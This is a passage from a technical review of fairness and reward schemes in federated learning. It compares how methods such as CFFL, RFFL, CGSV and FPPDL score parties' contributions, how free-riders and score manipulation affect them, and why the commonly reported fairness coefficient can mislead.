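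Wang and colleagues also want larger differences between rewards. They imagine three parties with contributions of 1, 9 and 11 that receive models worth 99, 99.2 and 99.3. The rewards correlate almost perfectly with the contributions, yet the weakest party receives nearly as much as the strongest. They therefore require each reward $\theta_i$ to satisfy

$$c_i<\theta_i<\frac{c_i+\max_k\theta_k}{2}.$$

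This would limit the weakest party to about 50 and the party that contributed 9 to about 54, although the second party's contribution was close to the best. The best-rewarded party can never meet the condition, because its reward would have to be both above and below its contribution. The rule only works if it exempts that party, and then a small difference in contribution can lead to a very large difference in reward.

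FedSAC's fairness theorem assumes that the loss function is $L$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex, so its curvature is at least $\mu$ and at most $L$. The theorem also requires $L\le\mu$, which forces the curvature to be the same everywhere and in every direction, and this is not true of a neural network's loss.

FedSAC's experimental results are stronger. With ten parties that held different numbers of classes of colour photographs, its best party reached 44.2% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for ordinary averaging, 42.1% for CFFL and 39.3% for CGSV. In this experiment, unlike in CFFL's, rewarding parties by contribution did not lower the best party's accuracy.

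*Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) uses a slimmable network, which still works when a party keeps only part of its width. All parties train the full network and randomly chosen narrower versions of it. When training ends, each party receives a width that matches its contribution. This avoids the problem of parties starting each round from different models. But the full model is on every party's computer during training, so a free-rider could copy it. Tastan and colleagues therefore assume that each party trains inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that its owner cannot read, and the scheme is not secure if that hardware is compromised.

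Their fairness condition covers each party's gain as well as its final accuracy. The narrowest network must be weak enough that the weakest party can be given no larger a gain than the strongest. In the earlier example, A has a 90% standalone model, B has an 80% one, and the joint model reaches 92%. A gains 2 points from the joint model, so the narrowest version must be no better than 82% to limit B's gain to 2 points as well.

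### Fresher models and more influence

In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) give newer models to parties that contribute more. The server first measures contributions for a while, treating all parties the same. Then in each round it picks some parties at random, favoring those that contributed more, and sends them the latest complete model. On average, a party with a 50% chance of being picked has a model that is one round old, and a party with a 10% chance has one that is nine rounds old. Once the joint model stops improving, an old copy is as good as a new one, so the parties that contributed less eventually catch up.

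This is a meaningful reward only when time matters. Lin and colleagues designed the scheme for data that keep arriving, such as medical scans, electricity use and share prices. For a credit model that banks train once and use for years, a delay of nine rounds would hardly matter.

*CoRe-Fed* (2026) rewards parties with influence over the joint model. When the server combines the updates, it gives more weight to parties whose internal representations of the data agree with the joint model's, and to those that have taken part less often recently. Influence suits parties with unusual data, who benefit from a joint model that fits them better. But weighting by agreement with the joint model can favour the majority, as the cosine scores do. Influence is also of little benefit when everyone's data are alike.

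### What weak parties lose and pass on

A weaker model can also make a party's next update less useful. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 10. The joint model and a strong party's model are at 9, but a weak party's model is at 4 because it missed earlier updates. Local training moves each party's model halfway to 10, so the strong party sends +0.5 and the weak one +3. The average, +1.75, moves the joint model past the best value to 10.75. In the next round, the strong party sends a negative update while the weak party still sends a positive one. If the server rescales both to the same length and gives the strong party more weight, as CGSV does, the weak party's cosine with the aggregate is −1. Its score falls even though its data are just as good, which reduces its quota.

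Lin and colleagues call the widening gap a "rich get richer" effect and warn that it can discourage weak parties from taking part. Wang and colleagues say the quota schemes lose accuracy because parties compute updates from inconsistent models.

The evidence is mixed on whether weak parties still do better than they would alone. Lyu and colleagues found that every party did in their experiments with FPPDL and CFFL. Lin and colleagues tested CGSV on images of tissue from colorectal cancer studies, with noise added to some parties' images. Accuracy averaged 15% during training, compared with 20% for standalone models. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments with colour photographs, even the best party under CGSV reached only 34.6%, compared with 41.2% for the best standalone model. Xu and colleagues had found the opposite on similar data, with 62% for CGSV and 49% for standalone models,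 but they used a different type of network. Some of CGSV's developers also worked on each of the less favourable papers, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the difference.

Measuring what weak parties lose compared with equal sharing requires the accuracy of the shared model, which the CGSV paper's main comparison does not include. For ten parties with different numbers of digit classes, average accuracy was 74% with CGSV and 53% with federated averaging. But the best party under federated averaging had 93%, so the parties did not all have the same model. According to Wang and colleagues, the parties in this baseline train for one more pass on their own data at the end. For a party with only one or two digits, that pass probably undoes much of what the shared model had learned about the other digits.

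### Paying in money instead

The obvious alternative is to give every party the best model and use payments to account for differences in contribution. Sim and colleagues give three reasons to avoid this. Hospitals and similar parties mainly want a good model, there may be no revenue to pay them from, and a party with valuable data may be unable to afford an entry fee. Xu and colleagues add that there is no clear way to convert between money and updates. Lin and colleagues point out that payments based on the whole training process can only be made at the end, so parties must join without knowing what they will receive.

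Money has one large advantage, which is that nobody has to use a worse model than necessary. Suppose that in the example with A and B, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000 to the party that gains it:

| Arrangement | A's gain | B's gain | Total | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint training | $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 points |
| Both get the 92% model | $20,000 | $120,000 | $140,000 | 0 |
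| A gets 92%, B gets 85% | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | 7 points |
| Both get 92%, B pays A $50,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $140,000 | 0 |

Giving B the 85% model instead of the best one wastes $70,000. With the payment, both parties gain more than they do with the weaker model.

But A may refuse to share equally, and B may be unable to pay. In that case, B is still $50,000 better off with the 85% model than with no joint training. Also, a payment can make up for A's lost lead only if B can afford to pay more than that lead is worth to A.

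This reply justifies weakening models only as much as is needed to keep the strong parties in. Sim and colleagues' $\rho$ and CGSV's $\beta$ let a group adjust the amount, but the experiments cannot show which values to choose, because the researchers decided in advance who would take part. A group could ask its strongest members before training what they would accept, but those members have an incentive to exaggerate.

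*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two kinds of reward for parties that keep their finished models private and share only predictions. Each party receives combined predictions and money according to its contribution and what it pays in. The parties can have different budgets, so a bank could pay for better predictions while a small clinic with useful data pays less.

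## Scoring when updates are hidden or participants cheat

Most of the scores described so far require someone to see each party's update. CFFL's server tests the updates separately, RFFL and CGSV compare their directions, and the Shapley estimators recombine them into coalitions. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, which hides the differences between parties that a score should measure.

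### Scoring labels instead of updates

FPPDL, by Lyu and colleagues, hides individual updates from the parties that buy them. In every round, a trusted dealer gives each party a secret number, and all the numbers add up to zero. Each seller adds its number to its update, and the buyer uses its own number to recover the sum of the updates. Two further layers of encryption stop anyone else from reading the messages.

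This is why FPPDL scores a party's labels and not its updates. A party with good data can therefore label honestly, send random numbers as its update and keep its credibility. Lyu and colleagues concede this, but argue that such a party is unlikely to end up with a reasonable model. That is doubtful, because the party still gets real updates from the others and doesn't have to add the random numbers to its own model. It loses out only if those numbers spoil the models the others use to compute their updates.

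Lyu and colleagues suggest that each party test the combined updates on data it has held back, and that the group stop training if most parties report low accuracy or no improvement. This would limit the damage but not identify the culprit. In FPPDL's dispute procedure, an accused supplier reveals its update as evidence, and a buyer who made a false accusation pays a fine. But a buyer who sees only the sum of the updates doesn't know whom to accuse.

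### Testing the sums of smaller groups

The server can learn more if it sees several different sums. *FedGT* (2023) puts the parties into overlapping groups, applies secure aggregation within each group and tests each group's sum. Suppose six parties form four groups of three, with each party in a different pair of groups. If there is one attacker and two groups fail the test, the attacker is the party that belongs to both. This weakens privacy, because each party's update is now hidden among three instead of six. The test only separates malicious parties from the rest, so it can't rank the honest ones.

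When different parties take part in each round, the server can compare the sums of their updates over time. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) uses this to identify parties that try to make the model worse. The same approach can also reveal whether a particular record is in a party's data, which undoes part of the protection secure aggregation is meant to give. The approach doesn't suit a few organisations that all take part in every round, because every sum includes all of them.

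### Two scores that work with secure aggregation

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores for organisations that always take part. Let $M_0$ be the joint model before a round, $M$ the joint model after it, and $U_i$ party $i$'s weighted update. Every party knows $M_0$ and $M$. Party $i$ also knows $U_i$, so it can build $M_0+U_i$, which contains only its own update, and $M-U_i$, which contains everyone else's. All parties measure performance $v$ on the same test set.

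Their first score, Fair-Private, averages what a party adds when it joins last, $v(M)-v(M-U_i)$, and what it adds when it joins first, $v(M_0+U_i)-v(M_0)$. The server then rescales these averages, $\alpha_i$, so that they add up to $v(M)$. In the earlier example, A adds 60 points when it joins first and nothing when it joins last, while C adds 30 in both cases. All three parties therefore score 30, as they did with the Shapley value. With nine parties, the method needs 20 model tests, compared with 512 for testing every coalition.

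Only party $i$ can build the two models that contain or leave out its own update, so it has to report its own results and can exaggerate them. The second score, Everybody-Else, uses the other parties' measurements instead:

$$e_i=\frac{1}{2(n-1)^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl([v(M)-v(M_0+U_j)]+[v(M-U_j)-v(M_0)]\bigr).$$

Each party $j$ measures how much the others add to its own update and how well they perform without that update. Party $i$ is one of those others whenever $j \neq i$, so it gets a share of the credit. The server again rescales the scores so that they add up to $v(M)$.

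The disadvantage of Everybody-Else is that a party gets credit even if it adds nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which A is worth 0, B is worth 1, C is worth 2, and every coalition is worth the sum of its members. Fair-Private gives them 0, 1 and 2, while Everybody-Else gives them 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The problem gets worse in larger groups. If the $\alpha_i$ of the $n$ parties add up to the joint model's improvement, as they do here, each party's score is $(n-1)^2$ times closer to an equal share under Everybody-Else than under Fair-Private. With ten parties, a free-rider would get about 99% of an equal share.

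Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, because real free-riders can send noise or random values instead of easily detected zeros. But a free-rider that sends a little noise hardly changes the model, so it would get almost as much as one that sends nothing. A group could subtract the lowest score from everyone's before dividing the reward, which would spread the scores out again. The weakest party would then get nothing, even if it was honest.

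### How closely the two scores match the Shapley value

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested both scores with nine parties that had different mixes of classes. For reference, they computed true Shapley values by letting every coalition train its own model. The table gives the rank correlations with those values:

| Data | Round-by-round Shapley | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
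| Skin lesions | 0.990 | 0.741 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Brain scans | 0.982 | 0.517 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| Tissue images | 0.966 | 0.749 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.996 | 0.483 | 0.831 | 0.841 |

Both scores were much better than leave-one-out. If all parties report honestly, the two formulas should produce the same ranking, because $e_i$ increases linearly with $\alpha_i$. The small differences in the table must come from something else, such as separate training runs. In the first column, rebuilding coalitions from saved updates ranked the parties in almost the same order as retraining did, which supports using it as a shortcut. However, it requires the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

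The scores became less accurate as the group grew. On the colour photographs, the correlation between Everybody-Else and the round-by-round values fell from 0.955 with 6 parties to 0.862 with 15, and the correlation for leave-one-out fell from 0.793 to 0.431. Scores taken later in training were more accurate. The correlation for Everybody-Else rose from 0.784 in the fifth round to 0.973 in the fifteenth.

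Cosine scores did far worse, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.211, but the version tested may have been a weak one. The text describes comparing updates, while the printed formula compares whole models, which point in nearly the same direction shortly after starting from the same parameters.

In another test, nine parties had between 0% and 100% random labels, and the server weighted each party's updates by its score. Both new scores gave a better joint model than equal weights, leave-one-out or cosines. They were also better at giving the lowest score to a single party that mislabelled its data. However, that party apparently reported its measurements honestly, which a real attacker might not do.

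### A loophole in Everybody-Else

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove that no party can directly manipulate its own Everybody-Else score, $e_i$, because its own measurements are not used to compute it. But its measurements are used to compute the other parties' scores, and the server rescales all the scores to a fixed total, so a party can raise its own final score by lowering the others'.

Suppose that in their example, A falsely reports that its update alone achieves the full value of 3 and that the others achieve 0 without it. B's unscaled value falls from 1 to 0.25 and C's from 1.25 to 0.5, while A's stays at 0.75. After rescaling, A has 1.5, B has 0.5 and C has 1, so the lie alone doubles A's score. It would also give A 1.5 under Fair-Private. The gain is smaller in larger groups. Among ten equally useful parties, a lie that reduces a party's reported measurements to zero would raise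 its share from 10% to about 11%.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a party can lower other parties' scores. In an experiment with six parties and brain scans, one party's report accounted for 13% to 31% of another's score. They suggest using a median instead of a sum, or looking for unusual reports, but did not test either defence. If the server left out the rescaling, the proof would hold, but parties could still harm each other and the scores would no longer add up to a fixed amount.

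The scores also limit how a group can reward its members. A party needs the complete joint model to compute $M-U_i$, so the group can't withhold parts of the aggregate update during training. The group would have to pay parties in money or wait until the end to give them different models, and by then they may have kept a copy of the best one. The parties also need the test set, and nothing in the method stops them from training on it.

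### What privacy noise does to a score

Differential privacy leaves the updates visible but adds noise, which makes scores less reliable. The length of the noise vector grows with the number of parameters. A standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 90,000 parameters gives a length of 0.01 × √90,000, or 3. If the real update has length 1, the cosine between it and its noisy version is about 0.32. Two parties with identical data would then send updates with a cosine of about 0.1.

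Noise also makes free-riders harder to distinguish from honest parties. Suppose ten honest parties with identical data train with two free-riders that send random numbers, and the server adds raw cosines to the old reputations as in RFFL. Without privacy noise, the free-riders fall below the removal threshold after about three rounds. With the noise just described, this takes about 13 rounds. More rounds help the server tell the two groups apart because only the honest updates share a common direction, but each round also weakens the privacy guarantee.

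In accuracy tests, noise can lower a party's score as well as make it less precise. A noisy update usually helps the model less than a clean one, so a party that adds more noise tends to score lower even if its data are just as good. Averaging over rounds doesn't remove this difference. The lower score is fair if the group rewards the updates it receives, but it penalises a hospital that must add more noise because its patient records are more sensitive.

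Lyu and colleagues add such noise in FDPDDL, with $\epsilon = 2$ for the updates, but their experiments do not isolate its effect on the scores. Comparing FDPDDL with FPPDL, which encrypts updates instead, gives a rough idea of how much the noise reduces accuracy. When four parties trained the simpler of two networks on photographs of house numbers, the best party reached 67.7% accuracy in FDPDDL and 73.7% in FPPDL. With 50 parties, the figures were 84.5% and 86.5%. The schemes differ in other ways too, so the noise may not explain the whole gap.

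### Free-riders and crude attacks

FDPDDL, CFFL and RFFL all caught crude free-riders early. In FDPDDL, Lyu and colleagues simulated free-riders that returned random labels and later sent random or specially crafted updates. The group excluded most of them before joint training began and the rest during it. Xu and Lyu added two free-riders to ten honest parties in RFFL, and the server removed both within five rounds.

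Removing these free-riders made the rewards fairer but did not make the models more accurate. Under ordinary federated averaging, the honest parties reached 97% accuracy on handwritten digits with the free-riders present, because the free-riders' random numbers largely cancel out. With RFFL they averaged 92.5%, closer to the 91% they reached by training alone than to the 96% they reached with RFFL when there were no free-riders. The drop from 96% is surprisingly large if the free-riders were gone after five of the 60 rounds.

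RFFL was much more useful against parties that sent large, harmful updates. When two attackers multiplied their updates by −100, accuracy under ordinary averaging fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Honest parties under RFFL kept 92% to 94% accuracy because the server rescales all updates to the same length.

A Shapley estimate is not necessarily better at catching attackers than a cosine-based score. Pejo and colleagues had one of five parties reverse its updates. Under ordinary averaging, the cosine-based ADP gave the attacker 0.145 and each honest party about 0.214. GTG-Shapley gave the attacker 0.184, but with a standard deviation of 0.042 between runs, which made it hard to distinguish from an honest party scoring 0.20. When the attacker instead mislabelled its data and the server used the robust Zeno rule, GTG-Shapley gave it the highest average score of the five, 0.210. Pejo and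 colleagues suggest that robust rules can limit an attacker's influence so much that the score no longer reflects the harm in its update.

### Parties that mislabel one class

An attacker that labels most of its data correctly is harder to detect. Xu and Lyu tested parties that labelled every 1 as a 7 but labelled the other nine digits correctly. With ten honest parties and two of these attackers, RFFL's server missed at least one attacker. RFFL's models still classified none of the 1s as 7s, but ordinary averaging misclassified only 0.2% of them, because the honest majority outweighed the attackers.

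With 11 attackers and ten honest parties, models trained with ordinary averaging misclassified 48.6% of the 1s as 7s, while those trained with RFFL still misclassified none. However, Xu and Lyu found in further experiments that the honest parties can lose so much reputation that the server expels them. The honest parties then train alone, which protects them from the wrong labels but leaves the joint model to the attackers.

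The server may expel honest parties even without the overwhelming number of attackers to which Xu and Lyu attribute the expulsions. With five honest parties, it removed them in almost every test, although attackers outnumbered them in only a third of the tests. This may be because honest updates become mostly noise once the model classifies digits well, while the attackers' updates keep pushing it in the same direction as long as its predictions differ from their labels. Rescaling all updates to the same length would strengthen that push.

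### Attacks on the scores themselves

A party may also want to raise its score without damaging the model. Pejo and colleagues tested this with census records and five parties. In single rounds, an attacker raised its GTG-Shapley score by 76% to 160% when the data were evenly spread, and by 54% to 68% when they were not. In the third and fourth rounds, leave-one-out scores rose by 155% to 214%. Many of the original scores were close to zero, so large percentages could mean small absolute changes. The results also varied widely between runs.

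Pejo and colleagues observe that this attack can improve the joint model, because the score rewards updates that lower the loss on the validation set. They say that the attacker deserves its higher score. That depends on whether the improvement carries over to new data. The attacker needed the full validation set, so its update may have overfitted to those examples. A second test set that no party has seen would help check this.

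An attacker could also lower another party's score with only 1% to 3% of the validation set. The attack had a statistically significant effect in every test with unevenly spread data, but little consistent effect on evenly spread census records. Many scores already undervalue parties with unusual data, and these parties are also the easiest to attack because they are easier to single out. The size of the effect is unclear because the published percentages for GTG-Shapley on uneven census data could mean a drop of about 1% or about 100%.

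When an attacker lowered a rival's score, the attacker's own score fell by more than the rival's in every case. Repeating the attack over many rounds also made the joint model noticeably worse, so the group could detect the attack by watching the loss. Both attacks require the attacker to see the other parties' updates before sending its own, which secure aggregation would prevent. Pejo and colleagues did not test their attacks against robust aggregation rules such as Krum, but they note that weaker attacks from earlier work had already evaded detectors designed to find harmful updates.

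Some valuation methods also rely on the parties to take part honestly in the evaluation. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, show that a party can exploit this to get its data significantly overvalued. They propose a measure, Truth-Shapley, under which honest participation is each party's best strategy. In their experiments, Truth-Shapley was robust to the attack, unlike existing measures.

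### Duplicate data and extra names

Cheating doesn't always require false data. In the earlier example, A and B hold the same data and C holds different data. Suppose A registers a second time under another name with an exact copy of its data. The effect on A's and C's shares of the total depends on the score:

| Score | A's share with one name | A's share with two | C's share before | C's share after |
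|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | 40% | 57% | 20% | 14% |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 33% | 44% | 33% | 33% |
| Fair-Private or Everybody-Else | 33% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Standalone accuracy gives full credit to each copy of the data. Under the Shapley value, any credit A gains comes only from B. Fair-Private credits each name with half the value it would add by joining first, even if three names have the same data, and the rescaling then reduces C's share as well.

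Under leave-one-out, A has no reason to register twice, and C would lose its whole score by doing so, because the group could do without either copy. But C would also lose its whole score if an honest fourth party joined with the same data. Under the Shapley value, C would then drop only from 30 points to 15. The measure that best resists deliberate copying therefore also penalizes parties most when their data overlap by chance.

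With Everybody-Else, a fake identity that sends an update of zero would get nearly an equal share in a large group, so a party doesn't even need to copy its data to claim a second share. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues exclude fake identities from the attacks they consider, which is reasonable for a few hospitals that know each other but not for an open network.

In cosine scoring, extra names also change the standard by which the server judges everyone. In the earlier example, parties 1 and 2 always send (1, 0) and party 3 sends (0, 1). If each party registers once, party 3 loses its share of the weight. If party 3 registers three times, the first aggregate points in the direction (2, 3), and parties 1 and 2 begin to lose theirs. If the server ignores earlier scores, both fall below RFFL's threshold after the fourth update. Mutual labelling has a similar weakness because each name gets a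 vote, so one party with three extra names could outvote three honest parties and decide which labels count as correct.

A small group can check who owns each participant and treat all of an owner's subsidiaries as one party. An open network could look for nearly identical updates, but honest parties with similar data also send similar updates. Under secure aggregation, the server can't compare individual updates.

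## Checking whether the scores follow real contribution

A scheme that catches cheats can still misjudge honest parties. Most researchers check for this with a single number, the fairness coefficient. It is the Pearson correlation, across parties, between each party's contribution $x_i$ and the accuracy $y_i$ of the model it receives:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{(n-1)\,s_x s_y},$$

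where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means and $s_x$ and $s_y$ the standard deviations. The coefficient is 1 if the accuracies rise in a straight line with the contributions, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the line falls.

Xu and Lyu give the example of three parties that contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 put the parties in the right order but give a correlation coefficient of 0.912, because the third party contributed far more than the others but its reward is only slightly higher. Rewards of 2, 4 and 20 give exactly 1. Models with accuracies of 92.01%, 92.02% and 92.10% also give exactly 1, because the coefficient ignores scale. The third party's model would then be only 0.09 percentage points more accurate than the first's, although it contributed ten times as much.

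In most experiments, $x_i$ is the party's standalone accuracy, and the formula doesn't include the scheme's own scores. The coefficient therefore measures how closely the final accuracies follow the standalone ones. It is evidence about contribution only to the extent that standalone accuracy reflects contribution.

### The reported figures

All five founding papers tested parties with different amounts of handwritten digits, about 600 images each on average:

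| Scheme | Coefficient, smallest group | Coefficient, largest group |
|---|---|---|
| FPPDL | 0.98 (4 parties) | 0.72 (50 parties) |
| FDPDDL | 0.95 (4 parties) | 0.75 (50 parties) |
| CFFL | 0.987 to 0.998 (5 parties) | 0.963 to 0.992 (20 parties) |
| RFFL | 0.985 (5 parties) | 0.979 (20 parties) |
| CGSV, with $\beta=1$ | 0.957 (10 parties) | 0.964 (20 parties) |

CFFL used a fully connected network, while the other schemes' figures come from convolutional networks, which suit images better. CFFL's ranges cover runs with and without local pre-training and with full or partial uploads.

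Results on other data were more mixed. For the hospital records, Lyu and colleagues report that FDPDDL's coefficient fell from 0.95 with 4 parties to 0.67 with 50. On census records, CFFL's coefficient fell from at least 0.97 with 5 parties to between 0.79 and 0.85 with 20. RFFL's coefficient was 0.996 on one set of film reviews but 0.66 on another, where CGSV's was 0.98. When ten parties had different numbers of digit classes, RFFL's coefficient was 0.998 and CGSV's was 0.945.

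A lower coefficient can be stronger evidence than a higher one if it comes from more parties. If contributions and accuracies were unrelated, a single run with 4 parties would give a coefficient of at least 0.98, positive or negative, about 2% of the time. A single run with 50 parties would reach 0.72 less than once in a hundred million times. The results for large groups therefore show a real, though weaker, link between standalone and final accuracy.

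### A perfect score without collaboration

If the parties never train together, each one's final model is its standalone model, so the two accuracies are equal for every party and the coefficient is exactly 1. Lyu and colleagues leave standalone training out of CFFL's fairness comparison because parties that don't collaborate have no rewards to divide. But a scheme in which parties share very little will also have a coefficient close to 1. This may be part of why local pre-training, which moves each party towards its standalone model, raised the coefficient in FPPDL.

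The coefficient can also be high when parties lose a lot of accuracy by collaborating. Xu and Lyu ran CFFL with ten parties that had different numbers of digit classes. The parties' models averaged 34% accuracy, and the best reached 44%. If the parties had trained alone, their models would have averaged 53%, and the best would have reached 92%. The coefficient was 0.81 even though the strongest party lost at least 48 percentage points.

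The coefficient can also be high when one party is very weak, even if the scheme misranks the others. Suppose four parties have standalone accuracies of 10%, 90%, 91% and 92%, and receive models with accuracies of 10%, 95%, 94% and 93%. The scheme has ranked the three strong parties in reverse order, but the coefficient is 0.999 because the gap between the weak party and the rest is much larger than the differences among the strong parties. The rank correlation is only 0.2. Experiments that give parties different numbers of classes can have this problem, because a party with data for only one digit gets about 10% accuracy alone.

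### When the measured contribution also sets the reward

In one set of FPPDL experiments, all parties had the same amount of data and differed only in their sharing levels. Lyu and colleagues then measured contribution as

$$x_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k\lambda_k}+\frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the sharing level and $a_i$ the standalone accuracy. Suppose four parties have sharing levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and standalone accuracies between 93% and 94%. The first term ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, while the second varies by less than 0.003. Measured contribution is then almost entirely the sharing level.

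The sharing level also sets how many points a party can exchange for update values. If the model has 10,000 parameters and every party has the same credibility, the four parties receive 3,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 6,000 values in the first round. Parties that share more receive more, even though the credibility scores don't distinguish between them. FPPDL's coefficient of 0.89 for four parties in this setting may therefore show only that its budget rule works as intended. It is weak evidence that mutual labelling recognises good data.

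CFFL's experiments have a similar weakness. The server multiplies each party's quota by the number of examples or classes the party declares, and in the experiments those numbers largely determine standalone accuracy, so the coefficient could be high even if the reputations were useless.

Xu and colleagues happened to test how far counting alone goes. One of their baselines sets quotas by the size of each party's dataset. When dataset sizes differed, it did about as well as CGSV:

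| Data | Parties | Quotas by dataset size | CGSV, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Handwritten digits | 20 | 0.996 | 0.964 |
| Small colour photographs | 10 | 0.920 | 0.988 |
| Film reviews, first set | 5 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Film reviews, second set | 5 | 0.971 | 0.982 |

Setting quotas by the number of examples gave a higher coefficient than CGSV in three of the five cases. CGSV was clearly better when parties had the same number of images but different numbers of classes, where the coefficients for quotas by size fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. Any scheme that can trust the declared sizes can therefore easily pass the tests with unequal amounts of data, which all the founding papers use.

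### Comparisons with equal sharing

Fairness schemes look best when compared with ordinary federated averaging, whose coefficient is often near zero or negative. But if all parties receive the same model, $s_y$ is zero and the coefficient is undefined. To get around this, the CFFL paper had the parties take turns. Each downloads the latest parameters, trains and uploads before the next one starts, so the final models show what the paper calls "insignificant performance differences". The coefficient is computed from these differences but doesn't depend on their size, so gaps of 0.01 points can produce the same value as gaps of 10 points.

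The baseline figures are erratic. For handwritten digits, an older method had coefficients of 0.91 with 5 parties, −0.78 with 10 and −0.82 with 20 when the parties shared only part of each update. When they shared complete updates, the coefficients were 0.85, 0.91 and 0.80.

The RFFL and CGSV papers, which have two authors in common, provide a further check. Both print the same accuracies for ordinary averaging in every setting, and the same coefficients for CFFL. Their coefficients for ordinary averaging differ:

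| Data and division | RFFL paper | CGSV paper |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10 parties, different amounts | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Digits, 10 parties, different numbers of classes | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Digits, 20 parties, different amounts | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Colour photographs, 10 parties, equal amounts | −0.43 | 0.18 |
| Colour photographs, 10 parties, different amounts | 0.41 | 0.97 |

The last row alone could turn ordinary averaging from a rather unfair method into an almost perfectly fair one. The second row is odd for another reason. The parties' final accuracies were almost the same as their standalone ones, averaging 53% in both cases, so the coefficient should be close to 1 if the parties kept roughly the same order. The accuracies and the coefficients may come from different stages of training. For example, the coefficients may have been calculated before a last pass over each party's own data,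 and the accuracies measured after it.

Chance affects the correlation coefficient most when there are few parties. With four parties and unrelated, normally distributed data, every coefficient from −1 to 1 is equally likely. FPPDL's coefficient for different sharing levels was 0.89, and a single run under these conditions would give at least that absolute value 11% of the time.

The FPPDL and FDPDDL papers average five runs, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. If the runs were independent, chance would produce an average correlation of at least 0.89, positive or negative, about once in 40,000 times. But the runs may not be fully independent if they all used the same division of the data. The CFFL paper mentions no averaging. Xu and Lyu fixed all random seeds for RFFL, so repeating a run on the same machine should give the same result but does not show how much the result depends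 on the seed.

Averaging also shows that some baseline figures are not just noise. In the FPPDL paper, the baseline's average coefficient was −0.97 with four parties and different amounts of data. Five independent runs with unrelated data would produce an average that low about once in 50 million times. One possible cause is that the parties took turns in a fixed order, which gave later parties newer models. If the parties with little data came last, the coefficient would be strongly negative in every run.

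The coefficient can be high even when the parties are nearly equal. When ten parties each had 600 randomly chosen digit images, their standalone accuracies were nearly the same, and both the average and the maximum were 91%. The coefficient was 0.83 for RFFL and 0.94 for CGSV. In RFFL, each party adds its own complete update to its model, so small peculiarities of its data could affect both its standalone and its final accuracy. RFFL's coefficient of 0.83 in this test is therefore weak evidence that the scheme can identify a better contributor.

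### Two very different results for CFFL

The most striking disagreement concerns CFFL itself. Both the CFFL paper and the RFFL appendix divide 3,000 digit images among five parties by a power law, so that each party has distinctly more than the one before. Both use batches of 16 images and the same learning rate. Other settings differ:

| | CFFL paper | RFFL appendix |
|---|---|---|
| CFFL's coefficient | 0.996 | 0.181 |
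| Ordinary averaging's coefficient | 0.031 | 0.951 |
| Network | Fully connected, layers of 128 and 64 units | Convolutional, two layers |
| Rounds | 30 | 60 |
| Passes over local data per round | 2 | 1 |
| Local pre-training | 5 passes | Not stated |

The two methods' results have nearly swapped. Pre-training can't explain this, because the CFFL paper reports 0.998 without it. Unfamiliarity with the scheme probably doesn't explain it either, since Xu and Lyu also co-wrote the CFFL paper.

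The different network may have contributed, but it does not fully explain the difference either. With the same convolutional network, Xu and Lyu found coefficients for CFFL of 0.918 with 10 parties and 0.947 with 20. Those runs used a higher learning rate, 0.25 instead of 0.15. CFFL may be sensitive to such settings, or the run with five parties may have gone badly. The RFFL paper does not discuss the difference.

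Chance alone could explain the later coefficient but not CFFL's original one. With five parties and two unrelated sets of values, a coefficient of at least 0.18 in absolute value occurs in 77% of runs, while one of at least 0.996 occurs about once in 3,700. CFFL's original result therefore reflects a real pattern under the settings it used. The later result suggests that this pattern is fragile, and that a group should not expect 0.996 without repeating the test on its own network and data.

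### Counting what each party gains

Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *CYCle*, criticize the coefficient with an example of two parties whose models have 60% and 80% accuracy when trained alone, and 70% and 70.1% after joint training. The coefficient is exactly 1, even though the weaker party gained 10 percentage points and the stronger party lost 9.9. With two parties, it is always 1 if the party with the more accurate model before joint training also has the more accurate model afterward.

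One proposed check is to compute each party's gain $G_i$, which is its final accuracy minus its standalone accuracy. A good scheme should have a high mean gain and a low spread, measured as the standard deviation of the gains across parties. In the example, the mean gain is 0.05 points and the spread is about 14 points, so the scheme clearly falls short on both.

Tastan and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler option of correlating contributions with gains in accuracy. A strong party has less room to improve, so almost any useful joint training would look unfair. For example, if the weaker party goes from 60% to 70%, the stronger would have to go from 80% to more than 90% for the correlation to be positive.

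To justify combining the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\nu$, they use an inequality that limits the probability of a party gaining nothing or losing:

$$P(G\le 0)\le\frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2+\mu^2}.$$

The bound holds only if the mean gain is positive, and it is often loose. If a scheme has a mean gain of 10 points and a spread of 5, the bound allows a 20% chance of a loss, although every party may have gained. In an experiment, listing each party's gain and counting those that lost is easier and more informative.

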